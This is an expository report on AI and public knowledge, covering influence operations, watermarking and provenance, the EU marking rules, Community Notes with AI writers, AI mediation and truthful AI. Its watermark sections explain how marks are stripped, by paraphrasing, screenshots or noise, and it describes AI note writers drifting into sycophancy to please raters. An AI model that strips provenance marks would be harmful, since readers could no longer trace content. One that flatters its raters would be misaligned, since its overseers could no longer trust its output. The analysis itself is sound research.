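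The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to write propaganda. They also ran a fake research centre. Much of what it published was apparently original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

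The stunt that spread furthest needed very little AI, because it relied on an email that anyone could have written without a chatbot. The operators said they had used a fake email address to pose as a regional education authority in Peru and had tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found, because a political figure responded in public.

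AI contributed more to the Iranian campaign, which invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles for small outlets. Almost 100 were published. At least 21, by four of the fake authors, appeared in the *Middle East Monitor*. Others appeared in the community section of the American site *Daily Kos*, where anyone can post without review. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write convincing articles a few years ago. Editors can no longer treat good English and a well-built argument as even weak evidence that a writer is genuine.

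OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This matches what Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) two years earlier. He said AI helps propagandists write and translate more, but doesn't help with their main problem, getting the material in front of people in a credible way. So the useful time to check is often when an outlet is deciding whether to accept an article, though small outlets have the fewest people to do it. Pages planted for chatbots to retrieve are an exception, since they need no human readers at first.

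The evidence has gaps. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so it would miss a campaign that ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Some of the evidence comes from the operators' reports to their bosses, and the Russian operators took credit for events they had not caused. Nobody measured whether readers believed the articles.

### Dismissing true evidence as fake

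Fakes that are easy to make also help people who want to deny something real. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". People can do this without AI, as the American mayor Jim Fouts did in 2017 when he called recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real. But now anyone can claim that a real recording was made with AI. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) helped set off a failed coup.

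*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested the tactic with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others read a made-up response calling the story false and misleading. That response either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed the politician's opponents.

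When people had read about the scandal, both statements raised support for the politician in the two experiments that compared text with video. Stressing uncertainty raised it by 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations, and blaming opponents by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first of those experiments, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial.

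When people had watched the same scandal on video, the denials mostly failed. Stressing uncertainty had no detectable effect in either experiment. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in one experiment but had no significant effect in the other.

The denials also did not generally reduce trust in the media or consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, two side effects that had been feared. Some participants may have cared more about having a reason to stay loyal than about knowing what had happened.

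It is unclear how much of this dividend comes from AI. Claiming that a report was misinformation worked better than apologising, but a plain denial, which politicians could always make, may have worked just as well. The experiments also ended in November 2022, before convincing AI video was common. People may trust video less now, which would make it weaker protection against false claims of misinformation than it was in the experiments. A politician's accusers therefore need a way to show that a recording is genuine.

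### Signed records from camera to screen

Provenance is a checkable record of where a text, image or recording came from and how it was changed. The main standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a protest with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera computes a fingerprint of the image, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single pixel. It adds details such as the time, then signs the whole record with a secret key stored inside the camera. When the photographer crops the picture, the editing software records the change, computes a fingerprint of the new version and signs a second record that refers to the first. A reader's browser or a checking tool can then recompute the fingerprint and verify each signature. If someone has painted in another protester since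 the last record was signed, the recomputed fingerprint will not match the one in that record.

AI companies use the same standard to mark their own output. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that image files made with Claude carry a signed note of that origin, which does not identify the user.

The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists taking a screenshot, re-saving the file and converting it to another format as ways to strip it. A missing record therefore proves nothing, especially as most genuine photographs never had one. A valid record can also mislead, because a camera will sign a real photograph of a staged scene or of a fake picture on a screen.

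These limits matter less to someone trying to prove that their own material is authentic. If a politician falsely accuses a news agency of faking a photograph, the agency can rebut the claim by producing the signed original. Forgers, however, will leave the signed record off their images.

### Watermarks in text and images

A watermark is part of the content, so copying and pasting does not remove it. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from several likely ones. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would do. To watermark the text, the developer replaces the random numbers used for this choice with numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can test whether the word choices match it. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published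 in 2024.

A simplified version shows why length matters. The key gives every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The model draws two candidates in the usual way and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if they tie. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times in four. If they are the same word, it scores 1 half the time. Suppose the candidates differ for a fifth of the words in a text. The share of words that score 1 is then:

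1/5 × 75% + 4/5 × 50% = 55%

Text written without the key scores 50% on average. In a 100-word passage, a score of 55% is weak evidence of marking, because nearly a fifth of unmarked passages that long would score at least 55% by chance. Fewer than one in 1,000 unmarked passages of 1,000 words would score that high.

Watermarks are weaker in factual writing and computer code, where there is less choice of next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so both candidates are the same and the watermarking key has no effect on which is picked.

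Watermarking text by influencing a model's word choices lowers quality only in texts under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports this as her reply to critics who say that influencing word choices must make the writing worse. When Google DeepMind used the method on part of Gemini's traffic, users' ratings did not differ significantly.

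Paraphrasing is a more serious problem. Whoever paraphrases the text chooses new words without the watermark's key, and each replacement also changes the scores of the few words after it. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark, but a complete rewrite removes it. A second AI system that doesn't watermark its output can do that rewrite in seconds, so removing the watermark takes as little effort as fabricating the text did.

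Watermarks can also cast suspicion on honest writers. Claude chooses every word of its translations, so a press release that a person wrote in French will carry the watermark once Claude translates it into English. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that companies could mark their own press releases by having Claude translate them or even clean them up. Proofreading is less of a risk, because nearly all the words remain the writer's. The watermark shows that Claude probably handled the text at some point, but not that Claude made up what it says.

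Image watermarks use pixels instead of words. The generator changes many pixels too slightly to see, in a pattern that matching software can recognise and that can survive a screenshot. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed such patterns by adding random noise to a picture and having another AI model clean it up (*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, 2023).

### Detectors and honest writers

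Detection software looks for habits that are common in AI writing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly", so it needs no key and can catch text from models without watermarks. But some people write that way too. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays by people taking an English test. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of them to AI.

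Detectors have improved since then, but a small error rate still matters when most writers are honest. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 letters, and AI wrote 50 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the AI letters and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Written by a person | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

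Of the 64 flagged letters, 19 were written by people, so 30% of the accusations are false. If AI had written only 10 of the 1,000 letters, the same detector would flag 9 of them and about 20 human letters, so more than two-thirds of the accusations would be false. An editor can reasonably use such a detector to choose which letters to examine. Rejecting every flagged letter would be unfair, and it would still let five AI letters through.

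### Europe's labelling rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires much of this marking. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Organisations that publish the output must tell people when it is a deepfake, or AI-generated text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. News organisations don't have to disclose AI-generated text if they review it and take editorial responsibility for it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

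These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market. That deadline has passed. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law does not say exactly how to mark content, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code. The European Commission published it on 10 June and describes it in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the Commission and the board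 of national regulators have since judged the code adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply with the law.

Under the code, providers should generally use both a signed record and a watermark, because neither works well enough alone. A screenshot removes the record but may leave the watermark. A caption may be too short to watermark, but the file containing it can carry a signed record. Providers must also offer a free way to detect their marks. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that a fact-checker currently has to try each company's checker in turn. The code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for a shared system that directs people to the right checker.

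The law requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC says no existing technique meets all four criteria. Access to detectors is also uneven. Anyone can use Anthropic's checker for files, but only approved groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers can use its watermark detector for text. With unlimited access, a forger could keep editing a text until it passed, but the restriction also prevents ordinary readers from checking text themselves.

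An invisible mark helps readers only if a website or app displays it. A publisher must still disclose a deepfake even if the provider has already marked the file, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg stresses. The duty to disclose does not cover people who use AI privately, and covert propagandists will ignore it. People running a downloadable model can often switch off its watermark. Most labelled material will therefore come from companies and honest users. Those labels are useful, but once readers are used to them, an unlabelled fake may look more genuine.

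### More papers for the same reviewers

Science has long relied on unpaid checking. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated in *A billion-dollar donation* that researchers spent more than 100 million hours reviewing each other's papers in 2020. AI now makes papers faster to write. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied three large sites where scientists post papers before review. Scientists who appeared to have started using language models posted about a third more papers on one site and over 50% more on the other two.

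Some of this is a gain, because researchers who struggled to write in English can now publish work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. But Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished, complex writing no longer indicated quality in papers written with AI. Reviewers short of time could once use such writing as a rough guide to which papers deserved attention, much as editors did with articles by strangers.

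Some journals have already been overwhelmed. In 2025 Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, reported that *Neurosurgical Review* had retracted 129 publications and paused some submissions after a surge of manuscripts apparently written with AI.

Invented references are the best-known sign of careless AI use. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that 55% of the references in short papers written by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those in papers written by GPT-4 did not exist. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones can search for real papers. Software can also largely solve this problem, because a journal can look up every reference automatically before a reviewer sees the paper. It is harder to tell whether a real reference supports the sentence it follows, and much harder to tell whether the authors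 did the experiment they report.

In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

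These are scientists' own estimates, and Google sells the kind of tools they were asked about. A longer list of untested ideas can also help a laboratory choose better ones. It becomes a problem for shared knowledge when researchers publish ideas faster than anyone can test them.

### Why a proof took a day to check

The situation is different in mathematics, where checking can take little effort. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*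 (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

They could do this because the proof was in Lean, a language that makes every step explicit. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the step, or on how persuasive it sounds. People still have to confirm that the final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, but this takes far less reading than going through the whole proof.

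Certification shows that the theorem is true but doesn't explain why. A 76,000-line version, posted five days after the first, is easier to study but still very long. Even without an explanation, knowing that the result is correct is very useful to other mathematicians who want to build on it.

A drug trial has no equivalent, because its conclusion depends on what happened to the patients as well as on the reasoning. Software can check the arithmetic, compare the results with the trial's published plan and spot numbers that look invented. A paper with carefully made-up data can pass all these checks. Checking the sums in Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism would not have revealed how he had chosen the 12 children. Honest results can also be wrong by chance, so other researchers have to repeat the work with new patients. Repeating a trial of whether a drug still works after two years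 takes at least two years, however quickly AI can analyse the results.

Signed records could help a little. A laboratory machine could sign its readings as a camera signs a photograph, which would make them harder to invent or alter later, though the signature would not show whose blood was tested.

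## Correcting errors through public notes and deliberation

A false claim can reach millions of people before anyone checks it, so a correction helps most when it appears beside the claim. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, puts corrections written by volunteers under misleading posts. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was called Twitter. X uses a bridging algorithm to choose which notes to show, a ranking method that favours content rated well by people who usually disagree. Meta has since adopted similar notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube and TikTok have tested their own versions.

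### From a proposed note to a displayed one

Suppose a popular post says that a city's polling stations close at 7 pm, when they actually close at 8. A volunteer writes a short note with the right time and a link to the election office. As *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains, new volunteers start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the final verdicts.

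At first, only other contributors see the note. They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which X's software converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. X recalculates the scores every hour. If the note qualifies, X holds it for a short time and then shows it to everyone who sees the post. Later ratings can still remove it, but X locks the result two weeks after the volunteer wrote the note.

X says it shows a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The software infers those points of view from how people have rated other notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core model:

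predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Generosity is how readily someone rates notes as helpful in general. The last term is positive when a note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it doesn't. The software searches for the values that best fit all the ratings. In practice, the viewpoint scale roughly follows politics, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

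To appear, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

For a simple example, let the overall mean be 0.4 and every rater's generosity 0, and put left-wing raters at −1 and right-wing raters at +1. If everyone on the left rates a note 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, the model has to satisfy two equations:

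0.4 + helpfulness − note's viewpoint = 1

0.4 + helpfulness + note's viewpoint = 0

The solution gives the note a helpfulness score of 0.1 and a viewpoint score of −0.5. The helpfulness score stays low because the note's viewpoint explains most of the praise from the left.

| Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | High enough to show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
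| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.45 | −0.15 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.25 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.50 | No |
| 1 | No ratings | 0.10 | −0.50 | No |

In the last row, many combinations of helpfulness and viewpoint would fit the left-wing raters' ratings equally well. The software chooses among them by penalising large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it attributes most of the praise to viewpoint. Another 900 left-wing raters would barely change the note's score, though the note would then easily win a majority vote.

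The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. It works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit. If a note's ratings average 0.6 above what the raters' generosity and viewpoints predict, its score is 0.32 after 10 ratings and 0.40 after 18.

### Accurate notes that often arrive late

Community notes have been accurate where researchers have checked them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study in which 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject because volunteers can cite a large body of published research, whereas they have much less to draw on when writing about very recent events.

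Notes also reduce sharing, especially when they appear quickly. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, cite one team that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared and another that found notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if the note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it took about 48 hours.

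According to Laprevotte, notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and earlier studies found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement happened before its note became visible. If the same is true of reposts, a note that cuts the remaining 20% by 46% prevents only about 9% of all reposts. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. During the 2022 US midterms, their median article came out four days after a false story first appeared.

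Most notes are never shown publicly. X shows about 9% of them, and Laprevotte reports that Meta published 6% and judged its system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. Many notes are rightly hidden because they are wrong or add nothing, but others only lack ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every condition of X's core model except the helpfulness score. About a third would have qualified if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had, but many stopped receiving ratings within days.

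Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings from both sides of the viewpoint scale are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, which raters liked about as much as notes that only X's system had published, but it missed about a quarter of the notes X did publish. On notes that both systems published, it was only 0.9 hours faster at the median, so it would improve coverage more than speed.

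Campbell (2026), in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, reported in July that X also planned to message users who had seen a post before it received a note. This could correct some beliefs, though it cannot undo reposts.

### When agreement and truth come apart

Agreement between people who usually disagree is a sensible proxy for truth, because left-wing and right-wing raters seldom have the same motive to approve a false note. But both groups can share a mistake that has nothing to do with politics.

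People lose about a tenth of their body heat through their heads, but many believe they lose most of it that way. Suppose a post gives the correct figure, and a volunteer adds a note disputing it with a link to an old survival manual. If raters on both sides trust the manual and rate the note 1, the note scores 0.60 in the example above, with a viewpoint of 0. X would then show a false correction under a true post. Recruiting a more politically balanced group of raters wouldn't prevent this.

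A true note can also fail because one side rejects it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claim began with screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating its totals. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed. If the left's ratings of such a note averaged 1 and the right's averaged 0.3, its helpfulness score in the example would be 0.25.

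Agreement can also break down after a note appears. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later disappeared. Once a note was visible, raters who usually agreed with its author became more supportive of it, and those who usually disagreed became more hostile. Notes on health, politics and posts by influential users were more likely to disappear. Some notes may have deserved to disappear, for example because new facts came out, but the split between the two groups of raters suggests that partisanship was often involved.

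A minority of raters can affect which notes appear. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that whether a note appears often depends on a few dozen very active users. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress chosen notes. X has safeguards outside the core model, and *Gaming Consensus* (2026) mentions software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together.

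X's rules may also discourage independent judgement. Since September 2022, X has scored contributors on whether their ratings match the final verdict, and a low score can prevent them from writing notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and raters' viewpoints predicted their ratings less well. The researchers think minority raters began to anticipate the majority's verdict. Raters might instead have started judging notes more on their merits, but that would not obviously explain why controversial subjects also attracted relatively fewer notes after the change.

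### AI writers and human raters

Volunteers have limited time to research and write notes, and language models can do both quickly. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting people and AI systems write notes while only people rate them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025.

An AI writer receives posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. It searches for evidence, drafts a note and submits it to human raters, who see it labeled as AI-written. New AI writers must first pass tests of their notes' links, tone and likely helpfulness. X then sets each writer's daily limit according to its net success rate, allowing 50 notes at 10% and 500 at 20%.

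Most of this output comes from X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful enough to show, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. On posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, it proposed its note first 60% of the time. X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. These are the company's figures for its own product, but the notes and ratings are public, so outsiders can check much of the analysis.

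*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the first seven months by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the reverse when they ran their own AI writer for three months. X showed 13% of the AI writer's notes and 18% of the human notes on the same posts. The comparisons differ because people can write about any post, including obscure ones that few raters see, while AI writers get posts that users have already flagged. On posts with both kinds of note in Li and Bakker's test, two-thirds of the human notes also came first, which gave them more time to collect ratings.

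Li and Bakker compared scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. In their analysis of all ratings, neutral and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the 0-to-1 scale, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. These results measure how much raters liked the notes, and only indirectly whether the notes were true.

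AI has sped up the writing of notes but not the rating of them. The R Street Institute found a median time to a verdict of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AI writers also have to wait for users to flag a post. In June, the median post was three hours old when it entered even the broadest feed available to them.

More notes could also overwhelm the raters. A note usually needs at least 10 ratings to appear. If contributors give 10,000 ratings a day, they can give 1,000 notes 10 ratings each. If AI doubles the number of notes and the ratings are spread evenly, each note gets five, which is usually too few to appear. X's limits on submissions reduce this danger, and the Community Writer deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but it means software sometimes predicts their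 verdict before most of them have seen the note.

AI note writers could also learn to imitate what raters like. Part of the Community Writer is a version of Grok trained on notes that people found helpful. Training on approval helped make ChatGPT sycophantic, and a note writer could similarly learn to sound neutral and well sourced without becoming more accurate. Bridging offers some protection because flattering one side is not enough, but it doesn't protect against errors that both sides find plausible. If one company's models write half the published notes, those errors could recur across many posts.

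The incentives also steer AI writers away from divisive subjects. The Community Writer uses software to predict which posts will receive a successful note and skips many of the others. Failed notes also reduce how many a writer can submit. Both save raters' time, but they discourage notes on claims like the one about Los Angeles, where a correction is useful but unlikely to pass.

So far, human raters have caught at least some AI mistakes. For example, the magazine CJR found that raters had kept an AI note calling Donald Trump a "private citizen" from appearing. People also still cover subjects that AI misses. In June, 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal, while 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues think people saw a good AI note and felt no need to write another. Some may also have lost interest, since earlier research found that people were far more likely to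 keep contributing if X showed their first note.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). This gives contributors more influence over the wording than voting alone, but it also takes more effort.

### The Habermas Machine

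Community Notes selects from notes that individual writers propose. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced a system that instead writes a statement on behalf of a group. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

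Each person in a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, based on what that person wrote. The system then combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and returns the winning statement or a few of the leading ones.

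Suppose five people rank three statements: lower the voting age now (A), keep it at 18 (B), or try 16 in local elections first (C). Two people rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks C first. Three of the five prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. The counting method picks a statement that a majority prefers to each of the others, so C wins even though only one person ranked it first.

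The participants rank the leading statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the group votes again. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the main study, which involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants rated the AI's statements above those of human mediators for clarity, informativeness and fairness. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the AI's statements, a clear but modest lead. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated vote contributed most to its success.

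These were short experiments in which nobody had to live with the result. People may also be less willing to take part when AI mediates. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that information about AI mediation can significantly reduce willingness to accept it in some groups. A critic named Volpe also objects that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system built to maximise agreement may undermine the kind of discussion it is named after.

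Participants in the original system have to read, write and return as the discussion goes on, which limits how many will take part. To involve more people, *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation to AI representatives. This saves participants time, but they may never hear the arguments that could have changed their minds.

The system also has no step that checks facts. If residents discussing whether to close a swimming pool all believe it loses £1 million a year when the accounts show £200,000, the winning statement could repeat the wrong figure and still receive everyone's approval. Agreement is a reasonable goal for questions of value, such as how much a town should spend on swimming, but the group needs the accounts to know what the pool costs, preferably before anyone writes an opinion.

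### Notes on web pages and AI answers

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "community notes for everything", where potentially misleading content anywhere on the internet would come with context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. For instance, a browser could show a note beside a news article, or a chatbot could show one below its answer.

The hardest part would be finding enough raters. X has ratings from about 1.5 million people and still leaves many notes undecided. If a web page has 1,000 readers and one in 200 rates notes, a note on it gets five ratings. A partisan site's readers may also come mostly from one side, so even a popular page could lack the ratings from both sides that bridging requires.

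One solution is to attach notes to claims instead of pages. Contributors would rate a note about a false polling time once, and software would show the note wherever the claim appeared. The software would have to recognise the same claim in different words without confusing it with similar claims. A note about voting rules in England could mislead readers if it appeared beside a correct statement about Scotland.

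Public notes are more necessary for AI answers because the wording varies between users and the conversations are private. A note about a claim could appear under every answer that repeats it, without anyone else reading the conversation. This would partly restore an advantage of Wikipedia and newspapers, where one careful reader's correction helps everyone. An AI company could also have its model read the notes before answering, which might prevent the mistake, but users would then not see that anyone had disputed the claim.

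Notes could also add to circular evidence if AI writers cite chatbot answers that drew on earlier notes. Requiring notes to link to original documents would help, as would signed records for photographs. But DiResta found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the AI writer often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere.

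A company with too few raters could use AI to predict their votes, as the Habermas Machine does when it chooses candidate statements, but people still vote on the Habermas Machine's result. Without a human vote, a note would show only that one AI system predicted people would agree with another. A more cautious company could start by limiting notes to widely repeated claims with a clear public record, such as claims about voting deadlines, and showing them to a random half of users. Researchers could then measure whether the people who saw the notes were more likely to know the right date.

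## Designing AI systems that help people find the truth

Public notes can fix an error only after an AI system has made it. Developers could also build systems that make fewer errors, admit what they don't know and make their claims easy to check. Testers need a precise definition of good behaviour to tell whether a system does these things.

### Truthful or honest?

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful AI system as one that avoids saying false things, whatever it believes. An honest system, by contrast, says only what it believes.

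Honesty is harder to check than truthfulness because researchers have no agreed way to read a language model's beliefs. Rewarding honesty can also lead a system to adopt false beliefs. Suppose training rewards a system both for honesty and for telling customers that its maker's product is the safest on the market. If the claim is false, the system can still earn both rewards by coming to believe it. Someone testing for truthfulness only has to compare the claim with the facts, whatever the system believes.

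No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Copilot's reply that named Francis as pope while giving the date of his death was negligent, because the system had the information it needed. Repeating an earthquake death toll that every news agency had got wrong would probably not be negligent. The standard would rise as AI improved.

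The test applies regardless of why the system made the statement or whether it harmed anyone. Harm is hard to trace, and people often don't know they have been deceived. Intent, which matters in most laws against human lying, is difficult to establish in a language model. Evans and colleagues think society can demand more of AI than of people, partly because reviewers can monitor machines more closely and partly because a chatbot's freedom to lie seems less worth protecting than a person's.

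One kind of institution could rule on statements that someone has challenged, and another could certify whole systems. Complaints alone would not expose a system that told experts the truth but misled people who knew little about the subject, because the experts would never see the false statements.

This standard does not cover true statements that mislead. A partial remedy is to ask the system whether a trusted third party would judge its last statement misleading. A truthful system could not falsely say no, though it could decline to answer.

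### What DeepMind's framework would require

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, say a trustworthy AI system should demonstrate competence, make claims others can test and refute, and behave honestly.

A system would have to demonstrate competence by meeting an agreed standard in each field before wide release, in tests supervised by experts. On vaccines, it should recognise that the scientific consensus is firm even if a search returns an official page that disputes it. On an open question, it should explain why experts disagree, for instance because data are missing or because they interpret the same data differently. It should also update related answers when given a new fact. If there is a new pope, for example, it may need to revise what it says about the Church's views. Most current tests use fixed questions and answers, so they don't check whether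 a system makes these updates.

To make its claims testable, an AI system should be able to list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting studies, and state what would change its conclusion. For example, a system that concludes vaccines do not cause autism might state that it would change its conclusion if several large, well-designed studies found more autism among vaccinated children than among otherwise similar unvaccinated ones. A reader could then look for such studies. A model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story made up afterwards, but a reader can still check the listed studies without knowing how the model reached its answer.

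Honesty includes avoiding falsehoods, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. A tester could give an AI system good new evidence against its answer and see whether it changes the answer, then insist without evidence that it is wrong and see whether it does the same.

Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them, and AI claims could be compared with them. Sanctuaries would preserve records rather than human skills, which the researchers propose to protect through education and the design of AI systems. For example, an assistant could ask students what they think of their essay's structure instead of offering to finish the essay.

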